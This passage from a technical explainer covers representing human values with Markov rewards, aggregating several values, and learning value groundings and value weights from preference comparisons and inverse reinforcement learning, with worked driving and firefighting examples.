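- Temporal γ-indifference: putting a step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the histories.

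The first four conditions alone guarantee a utility function u on histories whose expected value represents the preferences. A designer can then set each step's reward equal to the resulting change in u. This is the most general form of the repair by memory, and it may require the agent to remember its entire history.

Adding the last condition removes the need for memory. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five conditions hold exactly when there is a Markov reward r such that, for every step t and every history h that follows it, u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h). They also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

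Taking turns violates the last condition. If Ana is chosen on Monday, Ben is the better choice for Tuesday, and if Ben is chosen on Monday, Ana is the better choice. Multiplying a preference by a nonnegative factor can weaken or remove it but cannot reverse it.

The plain sum used for the car trip has the stronger requirement that γ(t) = 1 for every step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), call the corresponding axiom additivity and show that without it an agent may need a multiplier as well as a reward. For example, a person may feel that help counts for only half as much once the helper has lied to her. A multiplier of 0.5 on the lie captures this, but a plain sum of fixed rewards does not. They warn that in inverse reinforcement learning, a fitted reward may misrepresent an agent whose preferences nobody has checked against the axioms.

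Preferences can also concern things that never happen. In a second counterexample from Abel and colleagues, an acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. This assumption is reasonable when only results matter, but someone who values integrity may care what an agent would do if tempted, even if it never is.

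The other conditions rule out values discussed earlier. A driver who puts speed strictly ahead of fuel use violates continuity, since even a tiny chance of a faster trip outweighs a guaranteed fuel saving. A person who cannot compare two options violates completeness.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) drop completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two trajectories, in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. The person can prefer one trajectory, be indifferent, or answer that the two are incomparable, and the learner fits a vector of rewards instead of one number. In the theory behind their model, a person clearly prefers one trajectory only if it is better on every dimension.

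A dimension can combine several values. The driver who counted efficiency between one and four times as much as sustainability has two dimensions, x + y and 4x + y. But the extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more dimensions, no model that behaves as they require has a convex loss (an error measure with a single valley), so a learner can get stuck in a poor solution.

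### Priorities, minimum standards and risk

A designer may want to combine several values in some way other than a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies by their expected discounted return on each value. They prove that if a single Markov reward reproduces such a ranking in the same environment with the same discount factor, then some weighted sum of the rewards for the individual values does too.

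Additive rewards with fixed weights cannot express strict priority between values, maximising whichever value does worst, counting how many values reach a minimum standard, or maximising one value once another has reached a threshold, except in degenerate cases. For example, if the same value always does worst, maximising the worst value only requires maximising that one.

The weights that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues find for a strict priority order are not a counterexample, because they only have to put the right policies first, whereas Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. Under the weaker standard, any fixed, deterministic policy becomes optimal if the agent is rewarded for following it. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because agents in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies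 correctly.

Many people would rather have a certain return of 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this caution by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to each return. The certain return then scores 2.24, while the gamble averages 1.66. Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems concerns whether a new reward could produce these transformed returns directly, so that an ordinary agent would be cautious.

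A cautious agent might value each trajectory at the square root of its total reward. No second reward function can have these square roots as its totals if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Such a function would rank all infinite trajectories the same way as the original, and a theorem shows that when two rewards do this, the totals of one are a positive multiple of the totals of the other plus a constant. The square root is not of this form. The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that the environment makes impossible. In an environment shaped like a tree, where the agent never returns to an earlier state, a designer who knows the whole tree can build the cautious reward, but it would produce different behaviour in other environments.

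The same theorem is also useful for value learning. If a value is additive in this sense, a complete ranking of infinite trajectories determines everything about it except the unit and the zero point. A ranking of single options, by contrast, doesn't determine how far apart they are in value.

Freedom raises a different problem, because it depends on what a person could have done. A resident who stays at home all day has the same day whether or not the front door is locked, but if it is locked, she is not free to leave. Skalse and Abate call tasks that depend on such possibilities "modal". In any one environment, an ordinary reward can reproduce a modal task, for example by penalising every state from which the resident cannot get out. No single reward can do this in all environments, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible. If the robot moves to a house with different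 locks, someone has to work out the penalties again.

### Aggregating before or after the expectation

When results are uncertain, a non-linear function can rank plans differently depending on whether the agent applies it before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose a care robot has two plans for a resident whose family values her safety and her independence. The risky plan has an even chance of scoring (8, 0) or (0, 8) on safety and independence, and the steady plan always scores (3, 3). The family does not want to sacrifice either value, so it judges by the lower of the two scores.

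| Plan | Expected scores | Lower of the expected scores | Expected lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| Steady | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |

If the robot averages first and then takes the lower score, the risky plan wins 4 to 3. If it takes the lower score of each outcome and then averages, the steady plan wins 3 to 0. With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference. Weights of 0.5, for example, give the risky plan 4 and the steady plan 3 either way.

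For a single decision, the expected lower score seems closer to what the family wants, because the risky plan is certain to leave the resident with nothing on one value. But if the robot repeats the choice every day for a year and the family cares about the totals, the risky plan's lower total averages about 3.8 per day, so the plan scores higher by both methods.

A designer therefore has to specify whether to average returns before or after applying the utility function. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes the utility function as applying both to a policy's vector value, which is an expectation, and to the returns the agent accumulates. Skalse and Abate average first in their results on several values, but transform each total before averaging in their results on risk.

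The order of averaging and taking the lower score also determines whether memory can help. The outcomes (8, 0) and (0, 8) both have a lower score of 0, so the independence axiom requires a coin toss between them to be as bad as either one. Averaging first turns the toss into (4, 4), which has a lower score of 4. No reward can reproduce this ranking, even with unlimited memory, because expected rewards always satisfy independence. Taking the lower score first and then averaging gives an ordinary expected utility, which a reward can express once the agent's state includes the running total for each value.

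Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on "stock-augmented" decision-making, which extends the range of goals to ones such as keeping a total within limits.

An agent that dislikes variance falls between these cases. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If it subtracts more than twice the variance from its expected total, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, which makes the total exactly 1 every time. Bowling and colleagues say that adding memory to the state solves the problem, and a reward can produce this policy once the state includes the first number. But no reward can rank all the other policies as the agent does, because variance depends on the whole distribution of totals.

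### Weights that depend on context

Even when every value is additive, a person's weights may not be fixed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of drivers who generally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability when they enter a densely populated area. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, define two notions for such cases:

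- The contextual value system of an agent j is a function that assigns a value system, ≼_j^c, to each context c.
- A contextual value system function has the form A_j(c, e) = Σ_i w_i(c) × A_vi(e), where the weights for each context lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one.

The grounding is the same in every context and for every agent, and only the weights vary. A context could be the purpose of a trip, such as business or leisure. There is some evidence that purpose matters. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues grouped travellers by value system, the groups also reflected whether people were travelling for shopping or business.

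If the context includes the time of day, a flexible learner might infer different priorities at 9:00 and 9:01. The researchers therefore suggest limiting the number of contexts that trigger different value systems, though they do not say what the limit should be. Their suggested methods include clustering similar contexts and learning explicit rules.

Their proposed architecture has one module that learns the shared grounding from experts' comparisons and another that learns each agent's weights from comparisons labelled with a context. They published it in August 2025 without testing it, and it appears to be untested still. The 2026 article on learning agents' value systems still leaves context-dependent weights to future work.

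The definition gives each comparison one context, but the driver's context changes during a trip. A natural extension applies the current weights at every step. Suppose her weights are 3/4 for efficiency and 1/4 for sustainability, and they swap in a crowded district that contains the last two stretches of the city route.

| Route | Same weights everywhere | Weights swap in the district |
|---|---|---|
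| City | −1.850 | −2.000 |
| Motorway | −1.875 | −1.875 |

She takes the city route if her weights are fixed and the motorway if they swap. If two country roads had the same total scores as these routes, she would choose the one that matched the city route. No function of the total scores, linear or not, can produce both that choice and her choice of the motorway. A Markov reward can if the state records whether she is in the district.

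But because the weights sum to one, swapping them to give fuel more weight in the district also reduces the penalty for time spent there. Suppose a stretch outside the district takes 0.5 hours and a stretch inside it takes 0.9 hours, and both use 0.1 units of fuel. The outside stretch scores −0.4 and the inside one −0.3, so the car would drive through the crowded district even though that route is slower and saves no fuel. Raising the weight on fuel without lowering the weight on time would prevent this, but the weights would no longer sum to one in every context.

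*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) describes a simulated agent that learns how to weight achievement against energy in each state. The agent gave achievement all the weight in 2,760 observed states, and in 93.3% of these there were no batteries left to collect. It learned these context-dependent weights without a programmed threshold, but for its own tasks rather than from people's choices.

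*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent learn many policies in advance and switch between them according to the user's reactions. Nobody would have to define the contexts. But the agent has to displease the user before it can correct itself, and the paper acknowledges that its behaviour will always be one step behind.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) comes closest to testing context-dependent importance, but it puts the context in the features that the reward measures. In its example, a robot should keep its distance from a stove only when the stove is hot. The person's preference for safety over efficiency stays the same, while the importance of distance changes. In the terms of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, this changes the grounding but not the weights. The driver's case can be read similarly, since perhaps she cares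 about sustainability equally everywhere but thinks that burning fuel near many people does more harm.

Her choices alone may not distinguish the two readings, because only the product of weight and alignment affects the reward. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore ask users separately in which of two situations the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. With simulated users and a simulated robot arm, their method needed a tenth as many preference queries as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. In a study with 12 people, participants could teach the robot their own contextual preferences, which differed from person to person. If these differences belong to the grounding, a group cannot simply share one, as the contextual model assumes.

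## Learning what a value means from comparisons

A designer can write down value rewards for fuel and travel time, but would struggle to write them for professionalism in a burning building. The first of the two learning tasks is to recover these rewards from judgements about which of two trajectories is better aligned with a single value. Someone judging sustainability, for instance, should ignore that the motorway is slower.

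### Why good examples are not enough

One might instead ask an expert to act as sustainably as possible and apply inverse reinforcement learning to the result. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a very small example to show what goes wrong. There is one state with three actions, a, b and c, and the expert always chooses a. All of these reward functions (the numbers are illustrative) explain that behaviour equally well:

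| Reward for a | Reward for b | Reward for c | Implied order of b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | b is better |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | c is better |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | They tie |

More demonstrations would not help, because the expert would choose a every time. A single comparison between b and c settles their order.

How the rejected options rank matters a great deal when there are several values, because the best compromise is often not the best option for any one value. The driver who gave efficiency double weight took the ring road, which is neither the fastest route nor the most economical. An expert in efficiency would always demonstrate the city route, and an expert in sustainability would always demonstrate the motorway. Neither would drive on the ring road, so the learner would have to guess its scores.

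### Degrees of preference

The learner also needs to know how much better one trajectory is than another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore ask for a degree of preference y between 0 and 1, which they define with the Bradley-Terry model. For trajectories τ and τ′ and a value v:

y = exp(A_v(τ)) / [exp(A_v(τ)) + exp(A_v(τ′))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(A_v(τ)) gives y = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference A_v(τ) − A_v(τ′). Only the difference between the scores matters. If the trajectories are equally aligned, y is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as τ pulls ahead and 0 as it falls behind. For the city route compared with the motorway:

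| Value | City score | Motorway score | Difference | Degree of preference for the city route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −1.8 | −2.1 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| Sustainability | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.310 |

The calculation also works in reverse. The difference is the natural logarithm of y / (1 − y), so a learner that receives y = 0.574 can work out that the city route is 0.3 ahead.

Researchers usually read the output of the Bradley-Terry formula as a probability. On that reading, a person who compared the routes for efficiency 100 times would pick the city route about 57 times. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead treat the formula's output as a fixed quantity that a judge reports once.

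### The algorithm

The learner represents the reward for a value with a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are called its parameters. The network's input is a list of observable features of a state and action, such as the fuel used on a stretch of road. Adding up its outputs along a trajectory gives an estimated alignment score, and applying the Bradley-Terry formula to two estimated scores gives a predicted degree of preference, p. For a dataset D, the error to be minimised is:

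L = −(1/|D|) × Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

In the comparison for sustainability, y is 0.310. If the learner scores the routes equally, p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.619 at p = 0.310 and rises to 0.787 at p = 0.1. The loss is therefore higher both when the learner misses the motorway's advantage and when it exaggerates it.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Give the parameters starting values.
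2. Draw a batch of comparisons from the dataset.
3. For each comparison, add up the estimated rewards along both trajectories and calculate p.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on the batch.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of training steps.

The learner then does the same for the next value. (Anyone implementing this from the accepted manuscript should note that its update rule omits the minus sign in the loss, and would make the predictions worse if followed literally.)

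Suppose a simple learner estimates the sustainability of each stretch as −(θ1 × hours + θ2 × fuel). The correct parameters are 0 and 1, since only fuel counts, but the learner starts with 0.5 for both. It scores the city route at −1.9 and the motorway at −1.65, which gives p = 0.438, a value too favourable to the city route. One update with a learning rate of 1 changes the parameters to about 0.46 and 0.60 and lowers p to 0.415.

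If the learner continues with small steps, p reaches 0.310 and the fit is perfect, but the parameters end up at about 0.27 and 1.10. With these parameters, slow journeys count as somewhat unsustainable in themselves. One comparison cannot correct this, because many pairs of parameters produce the same difference between these two routes.

### When a learned grounding is good enough

The learned scores can differ from the original ones as long as they produce the same overall rankings. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call two groundings equivalent over a set of trajectories, under a set of linear aggregation functions, if every function in the set ranks the trajectories the same way with either grounding. This is stricter than the equivalence of two value system functions, which concerns only one ranking. An equivalent grounding has to preserve the rankings of a driver who cares mostly about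 time, a driver who cares mostly about fuel, and every driver in between.

Their first proposition is that the algorithm's learned score for every trajectory in the data differs from the true score by the same constant, C, under certain conditions. This holds if the degrees of preference are exact, the network can represent the true reward, training reaches the minimum of the loss, and a chain of comparisons connects every pair of trajectories in the data.

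At the minimum, p equals y for every comparison, so the learned difference between two compared trajectories equals the true difference. If the learned score of the city route is too high by 2, the motorway's score must also be too high by 2, and so must the score of every other route linked to them by a chain of comparisons. If no chain connects two groups of routes, the constant error can differ between the groups. For example, a learner that compared routes only within Madrid and within Shanghai could rank each city's routes perfectly without learning which city's routes were more sustainable.

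The second proposition shows that such constants do not matter. If the true score vector of every trajectory is b times the learned one plus a fixed vector K, with b positive, the true and learned groundings are equivalent under linear aggregation. K can shift each value's score by a different amount, but b must be the same for all values.

For example, suppose the learned efficiency scores are all 2 too high and the learned sustainability scores are all 1.5 too high. The city route then scores (0.2, −0.5) and the motorway (−0.1, 0.3). With the function 2x + y, their totals are −0.1 and 0.1, so the motorway still leads by 0.2, as it did with totals of −5.6 and −5.4. Doubling all the learned scores would double the lead without changing which route wins.

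### What plain rankings leave open

The main reason to ask for degrees of preference is the need for a common b. Suppose the judge says only that the city route is more efficient and the motorway more sustainable, which amounts to labels of 1 and 0. With these labels, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so the size of each gap depends on when training stops and on any limits built into the network. If the learned gaps were 3 for efficiency and 0.8 for sustainability, the function 2x + y would put the city route ahead by 5.2 when it is really behind by 0.2.

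Rankings of many overlapping trajectories contain more information about the rewards than one ranking of two routes, but never enough to determine their scale. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that even a faultless ranking of all possible trajectory fragments stays the same when every reward is multiplied by a positive constant. In some environments, the ranking determines the rewards of all possible transitions up to this constant. In others, the ranking also stays the same under any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero.

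A learner that handles each value separately could therefore end up with a different multiplier for each. If it then infers people's weights with the same grounding, the weights can compensate, as they can for a change of units, and the model would still predict the driver's choices. Weights taken from a questionnaire would not compensate in this way, so they could give the wrong routes. A distorted scale does more harm than mismatched multipliers, because if large differences in fuel shrink more than small ones, there may be no weights that reproduce the driver's ranking.

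A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Skalse and colleagues consider a judge whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, with a known parameter for how reliably the judge picks the better trajectory. With enough repetitions, the learner can infer how much better one trajectory is than another from how often the judge picks the worse one. In principle, comparisons of all possible trajectory fragments then determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the precise form of the errors.

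That assumption is doubtful for judgements about values. Anyone with a clock can tell that a trip of 1.8 hours is shorter than one of 2.1 hours, so people would pick the city route as more efficient every time, and the learner would infer an enormous gap between the routes. People might often misjudge fuel use because it is harder to see. The frequency of errors would then measure how difficult a comparison is, which may have little to do with how far apart the options are.

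### How many comparisons are necessary

The first proposition covers only trajectories in the data. To score new ones, the learner has to generalise from their features. The third proposition gives the best case, in which the true and learned rewards are both linear in p features. Comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are then enough to recover the reward exactly, including the constant.

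Each trajectory's feature totals, followed by a 1, form one row of a square matrix. The trajectories are "well-chosen" if this matrix has rank p + 1, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others.

The simple learner above has two features, so it needs three routes. The ring road takes 1.9 hours and uses 1.5 units of fuel, and the degree of preference for the city route over it on sustainability is 0.378. The two comparisons with the city route give two equations:

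0.3 × θ1 − 0.8 × θ2 = −0.8

0.1 × θ1 − 0.5 × θ2 = −0.5

The only solution is θ1 = 0 and θ2 = 1, so the learner infers that sustainability depends only on fuel. A third route exactly halfway between the city route and the motorway, at 1.95 hours and 1.6 units, would have added no information, because comparing it with the city route gives the first equation again with every number halved.

The condition can also fail for every choice of trajectories. Suppose the features include five indicators for the intensity of a fire, exactly one of which equals 1 at each step, and every trajectory lasts 50 steps. The five totals then always add up to 50, so the column of 1s in the matrix is a combination of the other columns and the rank is too low. Adding 0.1 to the parameter for every intensity would raise the score of every trajectory by 5, which would not affect any comparison.

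By the second proposition, this shift is harmless if all trajectories have the same length. Otherwise it favours longer ones, like any constant added to the reward of every step. Including trajectories of different lengths in the data would expose the error.

Some failures of the condition are harmless. If there were a second set of indicators, for the number of people in the building, the matrix would still have too low a rank. But adding 0.1 to every parameter in the first set and subtracting 0.1 from every parameter in the second would not change the reward for any step.

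Features that always vary together cause more serious problems. If every route in the data used fuel in strict proportion to time, a learner could attribute sustainability to either one and still fit every comparison. A wrong choice would show up only when someone switched to an electric car or found a fast road with little traffic. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also warn about spurious correlations in the data and recommend collecting trajectories that are relevant and sufficient to describe the task.

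### Firefighters and Roadworld

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulated environments. One, Firefighters, is a version of the burning building described earlier. It has the same two values, 400 states and five actions, but two of the actions are now preparing equipment and updating knowledge of the situation.

The true rewards depend on the situation. Evacuating someone without leaving the firefighter incapacitated scores 1 for proximity, but its professionalism score drops by 0.2 with each level of fire intensity. Preparing equipment scores 0.5 for professionalism the first time and −1 if the equipment is already prepared. These rewards are not linear in the features, so the researchers used a network with three hidden layers.

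One of the printed rules seems to be reversed. The article describes evacuation as less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but the formula subtracts 0.1 when knowledge is good. This does not affect the test, because the learner only has to recover whatever rule generated the comparisons. But it shows that a learned grounding can fit its data and still be wrong about the value.

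Roadworld works like the car trip but uses part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 road segments as its states. The agent travels to a fixed destination, and traffic never exceeds a road's capacity. The three values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency, whose rewards are the negatives of fuel use, a measure of discomfort and travel time.

Each cost is the length of the segment multiplied by a number that depends on the type of road. For fuel, discomfort and time, these numbers are 12, 30 and 14.29 on a primary road, and 20, 1 and 66.67 on a residential street. The researchers then rescale the costs to similar magnitudes. Comfortable routes tend to use slower streets than efficient ones.

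The Roadworld learner receives these same three costs as its features and multiplies them by positive weights that sum to one. To learn what sustainability means, it only has to discover that one cost should get all the weight. In Firefighters, the learner has to discover how the features interact.

### Results

For each value, the researchers generated 10,000 comparisons from a pool of 9,000 trajectories in Firefighters, and 7,000 comparisons from a pool of 2,500 in Roadworld. The trajectories came from a simulated agent that acted at random with probability 0.8 and otherwise chose the best action for the value, so the data included a lot of poor behaviour as well as good. Trajectories lasted 50 steps, or fewer in Roadworld if the agent reached its destination. The researchers selected pairs so that a chain of comparisons connected the training batches, trained each network for 200 iterations,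 and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

They then tested whether the learned groundings were equivalent to the true ones. They drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories, combined the values with various weights, and checked whether both groundings gave the same preference. They counted trajectories within 0.04 of each other as tied, which affected fewer than 7% of the comparisons.

| Environment | Combinations of weights tested | Average agreement with the true preferences |
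|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 6 | 98.7% to 99.5% |
| Roadworld | 10 | 100% in every case |

The Roadworld result is expected, given the third proposition. With three features, four well-chosen routes would have been enough in principle, and the learner had thousands. The Firefighters result is stronger evidence, because the network had to learn rules that no weighted sum of its inputs can express. However, random pairs can be far apart, so high average accuracy may not carry over to close decisions. The learned rewards for individual actions were also less accurate than in Roadworld.

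The Firefighters network recovered rewards in roughly the original range, even though comparisons between trajectories of equal length stay the same when a constant is added to every reward. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the recovered range to the network's final layer, which restricts every output to between −1 and 1. The true rewards already reach both ends of that range, so they cannot all be shifted up or down. A designer who did not know the true range could not rely on this restriction.

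Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues got less accurate results from plain labels in their 2026 paper on societies, where simulated agents said only which of two trajectories was better or that they were equal. In Firefighters, a grounding learned from a fixed dataset matched about 86% of the agents' judgements on each value. When the algorithm could also obtain judgements of trajectories it encountered during training, agreement rose to 97% for professionalism and 95% for proximity. In the simulated car environment, the corresponding method reached 89% for achievement and 88% for safety but only 75% for comfort.

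These figures do not isolate the effect of plain labels, because the experiments also differed in size. The fixed Firefighters dataset had 15 agents with 100 comparisons each per value, or 1,500 in all, while the other experiment had 10,000. The measure also reflects only the order of trajectories under one value at a time, so it would not detect a wrong scale.

### From exact numbers to human ratings

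Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues calculated every degree of preference in both environments from the true rewards, without human participants, so the data contained no rounding, mistakes or disagreement. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover a known reward from perfect data, but not whether people can provide data nearly that good. They have yet to run experiments with real data on sequential decisions.

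Making 10,000 comparisons for each of two values, at half a minute per comparison, would take about 167 hours. The researchers acknowledge that the need for human experts limits the size of real datasets, and they suggest active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions.

Few people could say that their degree of preference is 0.574 and not 0.6. As a substitute, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose that people rate the alignment of each trajectory on a scale from 1 to some number X. The ratings then replace the true scores in the Bradley-Terry formula:

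y = exp(rate(τ)) / [exp(rate(τ)) + exp(rate(τ′))]

On a five-point scale, a one-point difference gives a degree of preference of 0.731, and the largest difference gives 0.982. The city route's true degree of preference for efficiency is 0.574, which lies between a tie and a one-point lead, so the rater has to round it to one of the two.

Rounding can remove the trade-offs that the model exists to represent. Suppose a rater gives these scores:

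| Route | True scores (efficiency, sustainability) | Ratings (efficiency, sustainability) |
|---|---|---|
| City | (−1.8, −2.0) | (4, 2) |
| Ring road | (−1.9, −1.5) | (4, 3) |
| Motorway | (−2.1, −1.2) | (3, 3) |

The ratings are reasonable, but the ring road now does at least as well as the other routes on both values. A driver who weights the two values equally prefers the motorway, but under these ratings no non-negative weights can rank the motorway strictly first.

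A finer scale reduces rounding but would make nearly every comparison look almost absolute. On a scale from 1 to 100, for example, a difference of 10 points gives a degree of preference of 0.99995. The designer could first divide all the ratings by a constant, but the scales would be comparable only if the constant were the same for every value and a point of sustainability represented as large a difference as a point of efficiency. Raters have no obvious way to check the second condition.

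Ratings can also contradict one another. A rating only has to reflect the comparison between the two trajectories in its pair, so the same route may receive a 4 in one pair and a 3 in another. But the differences between ratings have to be consistent across pairs. If the city route beats the motorway by one point, and each ties with the ring road, no set of scores fits all three answers. The learner would end up with compromise scores that match none of the answers exactly.

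They also mention combining the judgements of many people, for instance by using the share who favour one trajectory as y. This avoids asking anyone for a number, but it measures agreement rather than the size of the difference between the trajectories. If all 100 members of a group say the city route is faster, y is 1, whether it saves eighteen minutes or three hours.

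## Inferring an agent's priorities from its behaviour

Once a learner has a grounding, it still has to find out how much each value matters to a particular person. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take the value rewards as given and look for the weights on them that best explain the person's trajectories.

### Allowing for imperfect choices

Suppose a driver takes the city route on 28 of 100 recorded trips, the ring road on 38 and the motorway on 34. If she always took her best route, all three would have to be equally good, which is possible only if both weights are zero. The learner therefore needs a model in which she is more likely to take a better route but not certain to.

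Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived such a model from the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The learner picks the distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy while matching the person's record in its average alignment with each value. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes the result as the least biased explanation of the data. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a more formal justification. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from those that fit the data, the choice with the highest entropy minimises the expected log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens.

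The driver's trips average −1.94 for efficiency and −1.538 for sustainability. With three routes, only one distribution has these averages, but in a city with thousands of routes, many distributions do. The principle selects one of them.

The solution has an exponential form, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains. For m values it is:

P(τ) = exp(w1 × A_v1(τ) + ... + wm × A_vm(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With only two trajectories, the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their weighted totals gives the probability of each.

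The size of the weights now matters as well as their ratio:

| Weights (efficiency, sustainability) | City | Ring road | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 1/3) | 31.5% | 34.8% | 33.7% |
| (2, 1) | 28.0% | 37.8% | 34.2% |
| (20, 10) | 3.5% | 70.5% | 25.9% |

All three rows rank the routes in the same order, but larger weights predict a driver who takes the best route more reliably. Rescaling the weights to sum to one preserves the ranking but changes these predictions.

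### The soft policy and visitation counts

Nobody can list every trajectory in a real road network, so the learner works out the probabilities one junction at a time. It starts at the end of the trip and works backwards with three formulas:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + the expected V of the next state

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Ordinary planning sets V(s) to the largest Q(s, a). The logarithm of the sum is a smoothed version of that maximum, so researchers call the method soft value iteration and the result a soft policy.

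Suppose the driver leaves home on either the city route or a slip road, which leads to a junction where she chooses between the ring road and the motorway. Her weights are (2, 1), and for simplicity the whole cost of a route counts when she commits to it. The junction then has a soft value of log(exp(−5.3) + exp(−5.4)) = −4.66. At home she compares this with −5.6 for the city route, which she takes 28% of the time. At the junction she takes the ring road 52.5% of the time, so it accounts for 37.8% of all trips, the same share as in the table.

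The learner also needs the state-action visitation count μ(s, a), which is the average number of times per trajectory that the agent takes action a in state s. For recorded behaviour, the learner adds up the occurrences and divides by the number of trajectories. For a policy, it starts with the probability of each initial state, moves that probability forward one step at a time, and adds up the probability that passes through each state-action pair. The driver's record gives counts of 0.28 for the city route, 0.72 for the slip road, 0.38 for the ring road and 0.34 for the motorway.

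The original method needs refining when actions have uncertain outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the method also rewards entropy from the environment's own randomness, so it can learn policies that seek out unpredictable states. A later version by Ziebart maximises causal entropy, which covers only the agent's choices and conditions each one on what has happened so far. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two versions are identical when every action has only one possible result. Both Firefighters and Roadworld meet this condition.

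### Why the gap between counts is the gradient

The best weights are those that make the recorded trajectories most probable. Taking the logarithm of P(τ) and averaging over the record gives the quantity to maximise:

L(w) = (average weighted total of the recorded trajectories) − log Z(w)

When one weight, w_i, increases slightly, the first term rises in proportion to the average alignment of the recorded trajectories with v_i. The second term, log Z, rises in proportion to the average alignment that the model predicts, because each trajectory contributes to Z in proportion to its probability. The slope is therefore the recorded average minus the predicted average.

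Alignment adds up over steps, so the learner can calculate both averages from the visitation counts. If μ is the recorded count and μ̂ the count under the current soft policy, then:

∂L/∂w_i = Σ_(s,a) [μ(s, a) − μ̂(s, a)] × R_vi(s, a)

If the person's behaviour serves a value better on average than the model predicts, the weight on that value should rise. When the person's average matches the model's for every value, the slope of L is zero and learning stops. In deterministic environments, every local maximum of L is a global maximum, although more than one set of weights can reach it.

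### One update by hand

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapt the algorithm from *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which represents the reward with a neural network. In their version, the network is a single linear layer whose only parameters are the value weights. They also count state-action pairs, where the earlier method counted only states. The algorithm has six steps:

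1. Choose starting weights between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the visitation counts of the observed agent.
3. Combine the value rewards into one reward using the current weights.
4. Find the soft policy for that reward and its visitation counts.
5. Change each weight by the slope above, multiplied by a step size.
6. Repeat from step 3 for a set number of training steps.

Suppose the learner starts with weights of (1, 1) for the driver's 100 trips. Only the three route choices have rewards, so the slip road does not affect the calculation.

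| Route | Recorded count | Predicted count | Recorded − predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.280 | 0.242 | 0.038 |
| Ring road | 0.380 | 0.360 | 0.020 |
| Motorway | 0.340 | 0.398 | −0.058 |

Multiplying the differences by the routes' scores, before rounding, gives the two slopes:

Efficiency: 0.038 × (−1.8) + 0.020 × (−1.9) − 0.058 × (−2.1) = 0.0155

Sustainability: 0.038 × (−2.0) + 0.020 × (−1.5) − 0.058 × (−1.2) = −0.0367

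The driver takes the motorway less often than the model predicts, so she saves more time and burns more fuel. With a step size of 10, the weights become 1.155 and 0.633. The predicted shares are now 29.4%, 36.0% and 34.6%, much closer to the record. Further updates bring the weights to about (2.10, 1.03). The record comes from a driver with weights of (2, 1), and the estimates differ from these only because her shares were rounded to whole trips.

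### Firefighters: nearly exact weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated six firefighters with soft policies. The firefighters' weights on professionalism and proximity ranged from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.2. The researchers ran the algorithm ten times for each agent, using both the true grounding and the grounding learned from comparisons.

With the true grounding, the learned weights matched the original ones to three decimal places. With the learned grounding, no weight was off by more than 0.002. For example, weights of (0.4, 0.6) were learned as (0.401, 0.601). The average gap in visitation counts was below 0.005 in every case.

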